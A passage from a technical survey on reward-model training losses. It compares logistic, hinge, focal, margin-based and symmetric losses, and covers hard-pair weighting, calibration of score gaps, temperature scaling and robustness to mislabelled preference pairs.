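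The tempered log is more informative because it distributes the gradient very differently, giving badly misranked pairs almost no weight. It still lost only 0.9 points on average. It had the best chat score in the table but nearly the worst on Chat-Hard, 4 points below the logistic loss. That pattern makes sense if a model needs misranked pairs to learn subtle distinctions but can learn obvious ones from pairs it already ranks correctly, though a single run can't establish this.

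Pointwise cross-entropy is the only clear failure, and the only one of the eight that isn't a function of the score gap. It treats the chosen response as a positive example and the rejected response as a negative one:

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log\left(1-\sigma(r_r)\right)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 8 and the rejected one scores 2. The pairwise logistic loss would be almost zero at this gap of 6, but cross-entropy still pushes the rejected score down with a weight of 0.88, because it trains every rejected response to score below zero. The rejected response to an easy prompt may be good, so cross-entropy has to fit differences between prompts that would cancel in a pairwise loss.

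*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting each response's reward separately with fitting the differences between responses, using squared losses on numerical rewards. It splits the reward into a part that the model can learn and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt. Fitting differences removes the second part, and with it an error term that remains in the paper's bound for separate fitting. For linear models neither method is always better, because taking differences can also make the estimates noisier. The theory doesn't cover cross-entropy on binary labels, but it identifies a disadvantage of separate fitting that Skywork's pointwise model also had.

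The comparison uses only one benchmark, RewardBench, and the training data overlapped with it. Its maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 training prompts might match test prompts. Retraining the logistic model without the contaminated pairs raised its average from 93.8 to 94.3, so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the score. But this small change to the data changed the average as much as switching from the hinge to the logistic loss did. Filtering the data more thoroughly, down to 66,000 pairs, raised the same model's average to 96.3.

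### Margins that change during training

Annotators' ratings cost money, and since 2025 several papers have tried to calculate each pair's margin from the model itself. They differ on which pairs should get large margins.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, want larger margins for harder pairs, meaning pairs whose responses are similar in content and close in score. For the chosen response $i$ and any rejected response $j$ in the batch, they define a cost

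$$C_{ij}=\gamma S_{ij}+(1-\gamma)\left(1-\sigma(r_i-r_j)\right)$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states and $\gamma$, usually 0.5, balances the two terms. They then use optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost, to match the chosen responses in the batch with the rejected ones. A pair's margin is the average cost of its matches.

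This measure of difficulty has two problems. Most of the possible matches are between responses to different prompts, whose scores aren't comparable under the Bradley-Terry model. And because optimal transport avoids high-cost matches, a chosen response that closely resembles the rejected response in its own pair will mostly be matched with other responses, so the pair's own difficulty may have little effect on its margin. The margin is also small. No cost can exceed 1, so neither can an average cost, and a margin of 1 raises the weight at a gap of 2 only from 0.12 to 0.27.

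The reported gain is nevertheless large for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. APLOT scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the plain logistic loss and 66.1% for a fixed margin of 1. Li and colleagues took those baseline figures from an earlier paper instead of running the baselines themselves. After tuning the learning rate, Xie and colleagues got 72.25% from the plain loss with the same model and a larger sample of the same dataset, so a weak baseline may account for much of the difference. APLOT's advantage mostly disappears against stronger baselines. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with APLOT on the Skywork data scored 92.1% on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5% that Liu and colleagues had reached with the plain logistic loss. APLOT led by 71.7% to 70.1% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark.

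Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, do nearly the reverse. Their reward model scores replies by fictional characters, and it keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head. The margin is the log-probability that the language model gives to the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one:

$$m=\log P(y_c)-\log P(y_r)$$

If the language model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response, the margin is positive and the pair keeps a high weight for longer. If it assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, the margin is negative. With $m=-3$, the weight is only 0.05 when the two rewards are tied. This margin therefore reduces the influence of labels that disagree with the language model's probabilities, whether or not those labels are correct. The margin also depends on length if the log-probabilities are sums over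 tokens, as in the printed formula. Longer texts usually have lower total probabilities, so a pair tends to have a smaller margin when the chosen response is the longer one.

The training loss also includes a small language-modeling term, which preserves the model's ability to write in character. Fang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and measured agreement with human labels on two qualities.

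| Training | Knowledge consistency | Character attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| With the margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| With the margin and the language-modeling term | 68.6% | 66.4% |

The margin accounts for most of the improvement. But the plain model was right on only 50.8% and 52.0% of pairs involving characters it hadn't seen in training, barely better than guessing. A method that improves such a poor baseline, trained on fewer than 5,000 pairs, might add little to a reward model that already works.

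APLOT and ChARM both report gains over the plain loss even though they favour opposite kinds of pairs. This may be because any positive margin delays saturation and makes the gradient shares more even, and this matters more than which pairs have the largest margins. In the Gemma comparison, the fixed margin of 1 raised reasoning accuracy from 64.8% to 72.7% without any information about difficulty, which fits this explanation. Shuffling the margins among the pairs would separate the two effects, but neither paper does this.

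Some developers combine several adjustments. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) uses a focal factor, a temperature, and a multiplier equal to the square root of the annotators' preference strength. With its mild settings of $\gamma=0.9$ and $T=1.3$, a pair at a gap of 2 has 16% of a tie's weight, compared with 24% under the logistic loss and less than 2% under a focal loss with $\gamma=2$. Its reward models beat the baselines on RM-Bench, but the baselines built on the same language models also use this loss, so the improvement comes from the new architecture and is not evidence for focal weighting.

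### Giving misranked pairs less weight

The focal loss assumes that a model learns most from the examples it gets wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, question this for DPO. They start from an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects the pairs that a policy misranks before training, even though those pairs have the largest gradient weights. If that effort is mostly wasted, it might be better spent on other pairs. Their loss multiplies the DPO loss by $p^\gamma$ instead of $(1-p)^\gamma$:

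$$L=-p^\gamma\log p,\qquad \text{weight}=p^\gamma(1-p)\,(1+\gamma\log p)$$

This lowers every pair's weight, and misranked pairs lose the most. With the setting Liu, Yu and colleagues use, $\gamma=0.05$, the weight peaks at 0.71 at a gap of about −2.2, although they describe the curve as bell-shaped with the highest weights near a gap of zero. A pair with a gap of −4 has a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.98. In the five-pair batch, the two misranked pairs still account for 69% of the gradient, down from 73%. FocalPO is therefore better understood as limiting the weight of the very worst pairs than as shifting weight to the well-ranked ones.

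The tests used two policies, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, here with a correction for length.

| Policy | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| | FocalPO | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| | FocalPO | 22.5 | 17.1 |

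The 6.5-point gain on Llama is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights. In the Mistral runs $\beta$ was 0.01, so the two log-probability ratios must differ by 100 to produce a gap of −1. Between gaps of −1 and 1, FocalPO changes the relative weight of any two pairs by at most about 10%. If the gaps in the Llama run were similarly small, some of the gain probably came from something other than the reweighting, such as the choice of learning rate.

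They also compared FocalPO with the ordinary focal factor, which focuses on misranked pairs. The ordinary factor did worse than DPO, and FocalPO did better. But the ordinary factor used $\gamma=1$, twenty times FocalPO's value. It cuts the weight at a gap of 2 by 77%, whereas FocalPO cuts the weight at a gap of −4 by 35%. The experiment is good evidence that strong emphasis on misranked pairs can hurt a DPO policy, but much weaker evidence about which direction is better when both changes are equally strong.

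### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Leaving out the hardest pairs gives a more direct test. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They trained policies with DPO on different random subsets of the data and recorded when each policy learned to rank each of 300 test pairs by a gap of at least 0.4. The policies learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run, and the order was similar across four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

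Tracking every pair at every step takes a lot of compute, so for the main experiments they used a measure that needs less. They split the training data in half, trained a policy on one half, and calculated the logistic loss for each pair in the other. They did this three times and averaged the results. A high loss means a policy trained on similar data still misranks the pair. These pairs would have the largest gradient weights if they arrived late in a single pass.

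Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were then trained on either all the pairs or only the easiest 50% or 60%. The smaller, easier sets gave better policies on both datasets. Across the four models, adding the difficult half of UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them from easiest to hardest, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

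Wrong labels might explain why hard pairs do harm. To test this, Gao, Li and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset, and performance still dropped. They concluded that mislabeling isn't the main cause. The test is weaker than it looks, because flipping a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of the hard pairs had wrong labels, flipping all of them would leave 70% wrong. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabeled pairs. Wrong labels could therefore still cause part of the harm.

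Their preferred explanation is that some distinctions are beyond the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard, and estimated the point where more data stopped helping. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. Mislabeled pairs should harm a model of any size, so this trend suggests that some of the hard pairs were correct and that the larger model could learn from them.

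All of this concerns policies. A reward model may handle hard pairs better because it only has to score a response, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of the words in it.

### When extra weight on hard pairs helps

Papers use "hard" for at least two kinds of pair. NormBT and APLOT give more weight to pairs whose responses are similar, while the focal loss gives more weight to pairs that the model misranks. Extra weight on pairs with similar responses can make up for their small gradients. NormBT's gains in reasoning don't contradict FocalPO's result, because the two methods reweight largely different pairs.

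The value of giving misranked pairs extra weight depends on how often the model and the labels are wrong. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the model's errors are unrelated to the labeling errors. Early in training, when the model ranks 70% of comparisons correctly, it disagrees with the label on 34% of all pairs: 27% where the model is wrong and 7% where the label is wrong. About a fifth of the misranked pairs are therefore mislabeled, and emphasizing them mostly corrects real mistakes. Once the model ranks 90% correctly, it disagrees with the label on 18% of all pairs. Half of those are mislabeled, so the emphasis does as much harm as good. If only 2% of labels were wrong, the mislabeled fraction would still be just 16% at 90% accuracy. Emphasizing misranked pairs is therefore safest early in training, on carefully checked labels, and with a model large enough to learn the distinctions.

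Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added safety pairs to the Skywork dataset. These pairs used adversarial prompts, written to trick a model into answering a harmful request. Adding them without further selection reduced the reward model's general accuracy more than it improved safety. When they kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly, safety improved with almost no decline elsewhere. Most of the rest of the dataset was easy by construction, since nearly three quarters of the pairs compared the best of five responses with the worst, as scored by another reward model. The eight losses they tested differ mainly in how they treat badly misranked pairs, and this dataset probably contained few such pairs. The differences between the losses could be considerably larger on raw user comparisons.

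## Whether score gaps can be read as probabilities

Benchmark accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, so reward models trained with different losses can have the same accuracy but very different score gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.85 means that 70% of people prefer the higher-scoring response. Roitman argues that a reward model's output isn't a calibrated probability, because only differences between scores affect the loss. This is a good reason not to read a single score as a probability, but the gaps could still be calibrated, depending on the loss, the labels and how long training lasts.

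### The gap that minimizes each loss

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and the dataset contains many labels for this pair. Let $\Delta$ be A's score minus B's, whichever response the annotator chose. A label for A costs $L(\Delta)$ and a label for B costs $L(-\Delta)$, so the average loss is

$$0.7\,L(\Delta)+0.3\,L(-\Delta)$$

A smooth loss is at its minimum when the labels favoring A push the score gap up as strongly as the labels favoring B push it down.

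- Under the logistic loss, the pulls balance when $0.7\,\sigma(-\Delta)=0.3\,\sigma(\Delta)$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta)=e^{\Delta}$, the best gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$.
- Under the squared loss, the best gap is $2q-1$, as shown earlier, which is 0.4 for $q=0.7$.
- Under the hinge loss with $m=1$, every label has a weight of 1 while the gap is between −1 and 1, so the net pull is 0.4 upwards. Beyond 1 the labels for A stop pulling and the labels for B still pull down. The best gap is therefore exactly 1.
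- Under the linear loss, the net pull is 0.4 upwards at every gap, so there is no finite minimum.

The table repeats the calculation for a 90% preference and adds some of the other losses. The last column shows how to turn the best gap back into a preference rate.

| Loss | Best gap at 70% | Best gap at 90% | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.85 | 2.2 | $\sigma(\Delta)$ |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 1.1 | $\sigma(2\Delta)$ |
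| Squared | 0.4 | 0.8 | $(1+\Delta)/2$ |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 0.32 | 0.82 | no simple formula |
| Hinge, $m=1$ | 1 | 1 | lost |
| Ramp | any gap of 1 or more | any gap of 1 or more | lost |
| Linear, sigmoid | none | none | lost |

The logistic, exponential and squared losses recover the strength of a preference, while the hinge and linear losses recover only its direction. Nishimori and colleagues call the first group strictly proper composite losses, meaning the score gap that minimizes the average loss is an invertible function of the preference rate. A symmetric loss, for which $L(\Delta)+L(-\Delta)$ always equals a constant $K$, cannot belong to this group. If a fraction $q$ of people prefer A, the average loss is $(2q-1)\,L(\Delta)+(1-q)K$. Changing $q$ from 0.7 to 0.9 rescales and shifts this curve, but the same gap still minimizes it.

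Changing the logistic loss can also mean that the sigmoid of a score gap no longer gives the preference probability. Applying the ordinary sigmoid to the focal-loss gaps in the table gives 58% and 69% instead of 70% and 90%. With a required margin, the sigmoid gives probabilities that are too high. For example, when $m=3$, the best gap for a 70% preference is about 3.3, which the sigmoid converts to 96%.

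These calculations choose each gap independently, but in a reward model the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps that minimize the logistic loss meet this constraint because log-odds add up, but those that minimize the squared loss generally don't. In the earlier example, people pick A over B and B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. If each comparison is equally common, minimizing the squared loss gives scores that imply 70%, 70% and 91%. The errors are small here, but more labels won't remove them.

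### When a contested pair stops pulling

For the logistic loss, the average pull on the gap has a simple form. If a fraction $q$ of labels favour A, it is

$$q\,\sigma(-\Delta)-(1-q)\,\sigma(\Delta)=q-\sigma(\Delta)$$

which is the true preference rate minus the predicted one. Suppose ten annotators label the pair and seven choose A. At a gap of 0.85, each of the seven labels pulls up with a weight of 0.3 and each of the three pulls down with 0.7, so both sides total 2.1 and cancel. The individual labels still have sizeable weights, and if they arrive in different batches they will jostle the gap back and forth around 0.85.

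If the only label favors A, no opposing label offsets it. It pushes the score gap up with a weight of 0.3 when the gap is 0.85, and keeps pushing with less and less weight as the gap grows. If the only annotator is among the 30% who prefer B, the label pushes the gap down with a weight of 0.7, which shrinks only as the model scores B higher relative to A.

Most preference pairs have one label, but the labels that cancel can come from different pairs. If a thousand pairs look alike to the model and 700 of the labels favour the more detailed response, the model does best by giving all of them a gap of 0.85. With fixed hidden states and labels that no head can fit perfectly, the head's gradient reaches zero when

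$$\sum_i \sigma(-\Delta_i)\,x_i=0$$

where $x_i$ is the chosen hidden state minus the rejected one. If one feature in the hidden state is length, this condition means that chosen responses are longer, on average, by exactly as much as the model's own probabilities predict. The same holds for every other feature. The model is then calibrated on average along each feature, though not necessarily for each pair.

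### Why logistic scores can still be overconfident

This cancellation fails when the network can tell the thousand pairs apart. A large network may find some detail, even one unrelated to quality, that distinguishes the 300 pairs where the annotator chose the shorter answer. It can then fit every label separately, as if all the annotators agreed.

Repeated passes over the data make score gaps more likely to overstate how much people agree. Once the model has memorized a pair's label, widening the gap reduces the training loss even where people are divided. A single pass can also cause overfitting, as the InstructGPT developers found. Accuracy may not reveal the problem, because held-out loss can rise while held-out errors become rarer, as happened with Soudry and colleagues' image classifier.

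Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that overconfident scoring is a basic limitation of standard Bradley-Terry reward models, because the model outputs one fixed score however uncertain that score is. Their alternative treats the features and the head's weights as random and averages the preference probability over their possible values, which lowers confidence. For example, if a score gap is equally likely to be 0 or 6, the average gap is 3, which implies a preference probability of 95%, but the average of the two probabilities, 50% and 99.8%, is only 75%.

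### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the predicted probabilities into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted preference turned out to be right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed rate}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If half the predictions average 90% but are right 80% of the time, and the other half average 60% and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.05.

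Measuring calibration on preference pairs requires an extra step, which is to count every pair in both orders. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, does this. If the evaluator always put the chosen response first, the first response would be the preferred one 100% of the time in every bin. A model that perfectly predicted pairs that split people 70 to 30 would then get an ECE of 0.42 instead of 0. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which measures the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models for control tasks, always puts the preferred item second, so a model may get a lower calibration error there partly by being more certain.

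*RewardUQ* trained reward models with the logistic loss, using several kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian head. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, every method had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1. An ECE just under 0.1 means that predictions are off by almost ten percentage points on average. The smaller model's predictions clustered near 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident. Uncertainty estimates improved less and less as the models grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident. Ordinary reward models may be less well calibrated, since the paper chose its training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback.

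In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses to each prompt. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items by dividing each $e^{r}$ by the sum of all four. A response that scores 2 when the other three score 0 has a probability of 71%. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because a small slip can ruin an answer.

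Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. A model that is always nearly certain has a calibration error close to its error rate, so among very overconfident models the more accurate one automatically looks better calibrated. Both benchmarks also use pairs or sets with a known best response, so they test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Whether a 70% prediction matches a 70–30 split among people is a slightly different question, and testing it would require many labels per pair.

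According to the derivations above, the logistic loss should produce the best-calibrated reward models without further adjustment, but no published study seems to compare the calibration of reward models trained with different losses.

### Rescaling the scores after training

Overconfidence can be partly corrected after training. Temperature scaling replaces $\sigma(\Delta)$ with $\sigma(\Delta/T)$ and chooses the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on held-out pairs. With $T=3$, a gap of 6 implies 88% instead of 99.8%. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies temperature scaling to reward models that score the steps of a solution. It also uses isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve instead of a sigmoid.

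The correction can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them substantially overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. An original confidence of 99.9% falls to 93% at a temperature of 2.7 and to 68% at 9.0. These models aren't reward models, so the range shows only how far a language model's confidence can be from its accuracy.

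A more flexible curve could also correct the distortion from a focal factor or a fixed margin, because those losses still give stronger preferences larger gaps. But if the hinge loss gave a 70% preference and a 90% preference the same gap of exactly 1, the curve couldn't separate them. In practice, hinge gaps will vary because all pairs share the model's weights and training ends early, so rescaling might recover some of the lost information.

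*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that probabilities calibrated for one distribution of comparisons may not be calibrated for another. Reinforcement learning changes the responses that the reward model scores, so a temperature fitted before that training may no longer give calibrated probabilities halfway through it.

### The argument that ordering is enough

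Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that developers don't need calibrated probabilities. Reward models are used to find good responses, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best response. They therefore propose aiming for order consistency, which means that the learned reward ranks responses in the same order as the true one. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is one way to achieve this, but it also involves estimating probabilities, which may be a harder problem.

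They support the argument with a theorem showing that a model that nearly always agrees with the labels must also tend to agree with the true order. The guarantee is weak, and the experiments are better evidence. Even if a model agrees with 99% of labels, the bound ensures the correct order for at most 60% of comparisons, and real annotators agree with one another far less than 99% of the time.

Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier that looks at one response at a time and predicts whether annotators chose it. The classifier's output before the sigmoid serves as the reward. The experiments covered

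- six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without further fine-tuning
- two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness
- three ways of picking the two responses: at random, similar in quality, or far apart in quality
- six levels of label noise, with 5% to 38% of labels wrong
- four dataset sizes, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons
- three reward models: a small Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same kind of network, and a classifier built from decision trees
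- five random seeds.

Multiplied together, these make 12,960 runs. A gold reward model supplied the labels, and each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to every test prompt. The score measured how much the gold reward improved.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, and did so at every dataset size. Their performance also fell less as the labels became noisier, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. In a separate comparison, labelling pairs of responses to different prompts gave better reward models than labelling pairs for the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality.

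This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' test of eight losses, where pointwise cross-entropy, essentially the same classifier objective, was the clear failure. Label noise may explain some of the difference. Most of the Skywork pairs were easy by construction, so probably few of their labels were wrong, and Sun and colleagues also found Bradley-Terry stronger when few labels were wrong. The models also differed: Sun and colleagues trained small models on fixed embeddings, while Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter language model.

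The 12,960 runs don't settle whether magnitudes matter, because best-of-500 selection uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ordered the responses correctly would get a perfect result even if the gaps between its scores were badly wrong. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because running reinforcement learning for every configuration would have taken too much computation. The classifier is trained with cross-entropy, a proper loss, and estimates the probability that a response beats whatever it is compared with, so it isn't an example of an order-only loss either. The runs therefore show that Bradley-Terry isn't necessary for good best-of-N selection, but they don't test the hinge or linear loss.

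### Training a policy with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes moving away from the reference model by a multiple $\beta$ of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Nishimori and colleagues prove that correct ordering is enough for this policy to have a higher average true reward than the reference model, if the responses aren't all equally good and the reference model gives each of them some probability. The exponential factor grows with the score, so a correctly ordered reward always moves probability from worse responses to better ones.

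The theorem guarantees some improvement, but not the best trade-off. Suppose two prompts each have two responses, the reference model gives each response 50%, and $\beta=1$. People prefer the better response 70% of the time for the first prompt and 90% for the second. With the logistic loss's ideal gaps, the policy gives the better responses probabilities of 70% and 90%. With the hinge loss's ideal gaps, it gives them 73% each, which is slightly too high for the first prompt and too low for the second. Adjusting $\beta$ would fix an error in the overall scale, but it can't fix this one because the two gaps would still be equal.

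The problem is more serious when prompts share a policy. Suppose a change in writing style raises the true reward by 0.2 on nine prompts out of ten and lowers it by 3 on the tenth. The average change is −0.12. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but makes every score gap 1 would show an average improvement of 0.8, and training would adopt the style. The theorem avoids this case because it assumes the policy can be optimized separately for each prompt. Best-of-N selection also avoids it, since it chooses the response to each prompt separately.

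### Averaging several rewards

Developers may also add up scores from several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Suppose 70% of people find response A more helpful, but 90% find B more harmless. With logistic loss, the gaps for A over B are 0.85 and −2.2, which add up to −1.35, so B scores higher. With hinge loss, the gaps are 1 and −1, so the responses tie. All four models rank the responses correctly, but the totals lead to different decisions. Even with calibrated gaps, developers still have to decide whether one unit of helpfulness is worth one unit of harmlessness.

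In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged a Bradley-Terry score with the scores of a second model, trained by regression on ratings of several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. On prompts unlike the training data, best-of-N selection did worse with the combined score than with the Bradley-Terry score alone. They attribute this to the weakness of the second model. A mismatch of units could also have contributed, since regression ties the second model's scores to the rating scale, while training sets the scale of a Bradley-Terry score. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

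### Knowing when to abstain

A reward model can also abstain, for instance by sending uncertain pairs to a human. For this, it has to rank pairs by confidence as well as order the responses within each pair. If it gives a 70% preference and a 90% preference the same score gap, the gap doesn't show which pair needs checking.

A developer with a fixed budget for reviews, though, doesn't need calibration for this task, only a ranking of items by confidence. *Safety-Flag* sent the half of the items on which each moderator was least confident to a reviewer. The error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half for Gemma-2-9B, and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Temperature scaling can't change these figures because it doesn't change the order of the items by confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for language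 models that state their confidence in medical answers. The best temperature there was about 48, which narrowed the range of confidences from 50–100% to 50–62% without necessarily improving abstention.

Probabilities matter when the developer chooses pairs for review by their chance of error instead of reviewing a fixed number. If a wrong choice costs ten times as much as a review, a reviewer should see every pair with more than a 10% chance of error. An overconfident reward model would put too few pairs above that threshold, even if it ranked them perfectly by difficulty.

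## What each loss does with wrong labels

If an annotator picks the worse response, the reward model may score the better one 6 points higher while the dataset lists it as rejected, giving the pair a gap of −6. Gaps about this large occur in real data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. One pair about studying for a test had an average gap of −5.86 across the models, which they attribute to a wrong label.

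A mislabelled pair with a gap of −6 gets a gradient weight of about 1 under the logistic, hinge and linear losses, and 0.0025 under the sigmoid loss. The damage it does also depends on how much weight the loss gives to similar pairs with correct labels, so the linear and logistic losses can differ in safety even though they weight the mislabelled pair about equally. Suppose many pairs look alike to the model, and it scores the better response 6 points higher in each. The correctly labelled pairs then have gaps of 6, and their gradients oppose the gradient from the mislabelled pair.

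| Loss | Weight if mislabelled (Δ = −6) | Weight if correctly labelled (Δ = 6) | Correct labels needed to offset one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 403 | 0.0025 | about 163,000 |
| Logistic | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 403 |
| Hinge, $m=1$ | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | neither pulls |

When one label in ten is wrong, the logistic loss shrinks the reward gap on these pairs from 6 to 2.2, where the gradient from nine correct labels balances the gradient from one wrong label. Under the linear and sigmoid losses, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones at every gap, so the combined gradient always widens it.

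### Why flipped labels cancel under a symmetric loss

Suppose every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round, whatever the pair. If $\Delta$ is the gap under the correct label, the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,L(-\Delta)$$

A symmetric loss has $L(\Delta)+L(-\Delta)=K$ for some constant $K$. Substituting $K-L(\Delta)$ for $L(-\Delta)$ gives

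$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,L(\Delta)+\varepsilon K$$

When the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, flips multiply the expected loss by a positive number and add a constant, neither of which moves the minimum. With unlimited data, training on flipped labels therefore gives the same model as training on clean ones. Nishimori and colleagues extend this argument from classification to reward models. With limited data, flips still do harm because they shrink the average gradient while the random variation between labels remains. At a 40% flip rate, the average gradient is a fifth of its clean size, so the same precision takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2=25$ times as many labels.

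The linear loss is the only convex loss with this property, up to rescaling and shifting. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove this by showing that if $L$ and $K-L$ are both convex, the graph of $L$ cannot bend in either direction, so it is a straight line. Every other symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid or ramp loss, is non-convex.

For the logistic loss, $L(-\Delta)=L(\Delta)+\Delta$, so if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped, the average loss is $L(\Delta)+\varepsilon\Delta$. The extra term adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to the gradient with respect to each gap, which pushes every gap down. This doesn't change the ranking if the model can set each gap freely and has enough labels. For example, with 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference looks like a 74% preference, and the gap that minimizes the loss drops from 2.2 to 1.05 but stays positive.

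The ranking can fail when pairs share weights. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random flips can leave a linear model no better than guessing under any convex loss that falls to zero as the gap grows. In a rescaled version of their two-feature example, a quarter of the pairs have a hidden-state difference of $(20,0)$, a quarter have $(1,5)$, and half have $(1,-1)$. The head $w=(1,0)$ ranks them all correctly. With 10% flips, the logistic loss is smallest near $w=(0.146,\,0.176)$, which gives gaps of 2.9, 1.0 and −0.03, so half the pairs are misranked. Flipped pairs with very large gaps add a large loss, which keeps the first weight small, and the $(1,5)$ pairs then push the second weight too high for the $(1,-1)$ pairs. A constant term in the model would remove the problem, but in a reward model it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

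The linear loss points the head along the average difference, $(5.75,\,0.75)$, and ranks every pair correctly. Random flips shorten this average but don't change its direction. In a test by van Rooyen and colleagues on data of this type, the hinge loss misclassified 15% of examples with 10% flips and 42% with 40% flips, while the linear loss made no errors at either level. Random flips also don't change the direction that the squared loss learns in a linear model, although this loss isn't symmetric. In the regression solution for IPO given earlier, flips shrink the sum of the differences but don't affect the inverse matrix.

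### Reward models for handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues tested five losses on pairs of images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The true reward of an image is its digit, and the Bradley-Terry model generates the labels, so a 2 beats a 1 with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. They then flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. They trained each reward model, a small image network, for 100 passes through 10,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the model gave the larger digit the higher score, averaged over five seeds.

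| Added flips | Ramp | Sigmoid | Logistic | Hinge | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| 10% | 89.9 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 86.8 | 85.6 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| 30% | 82.2 | 80.9 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| 40% | 70.8 | 68.8 | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 |

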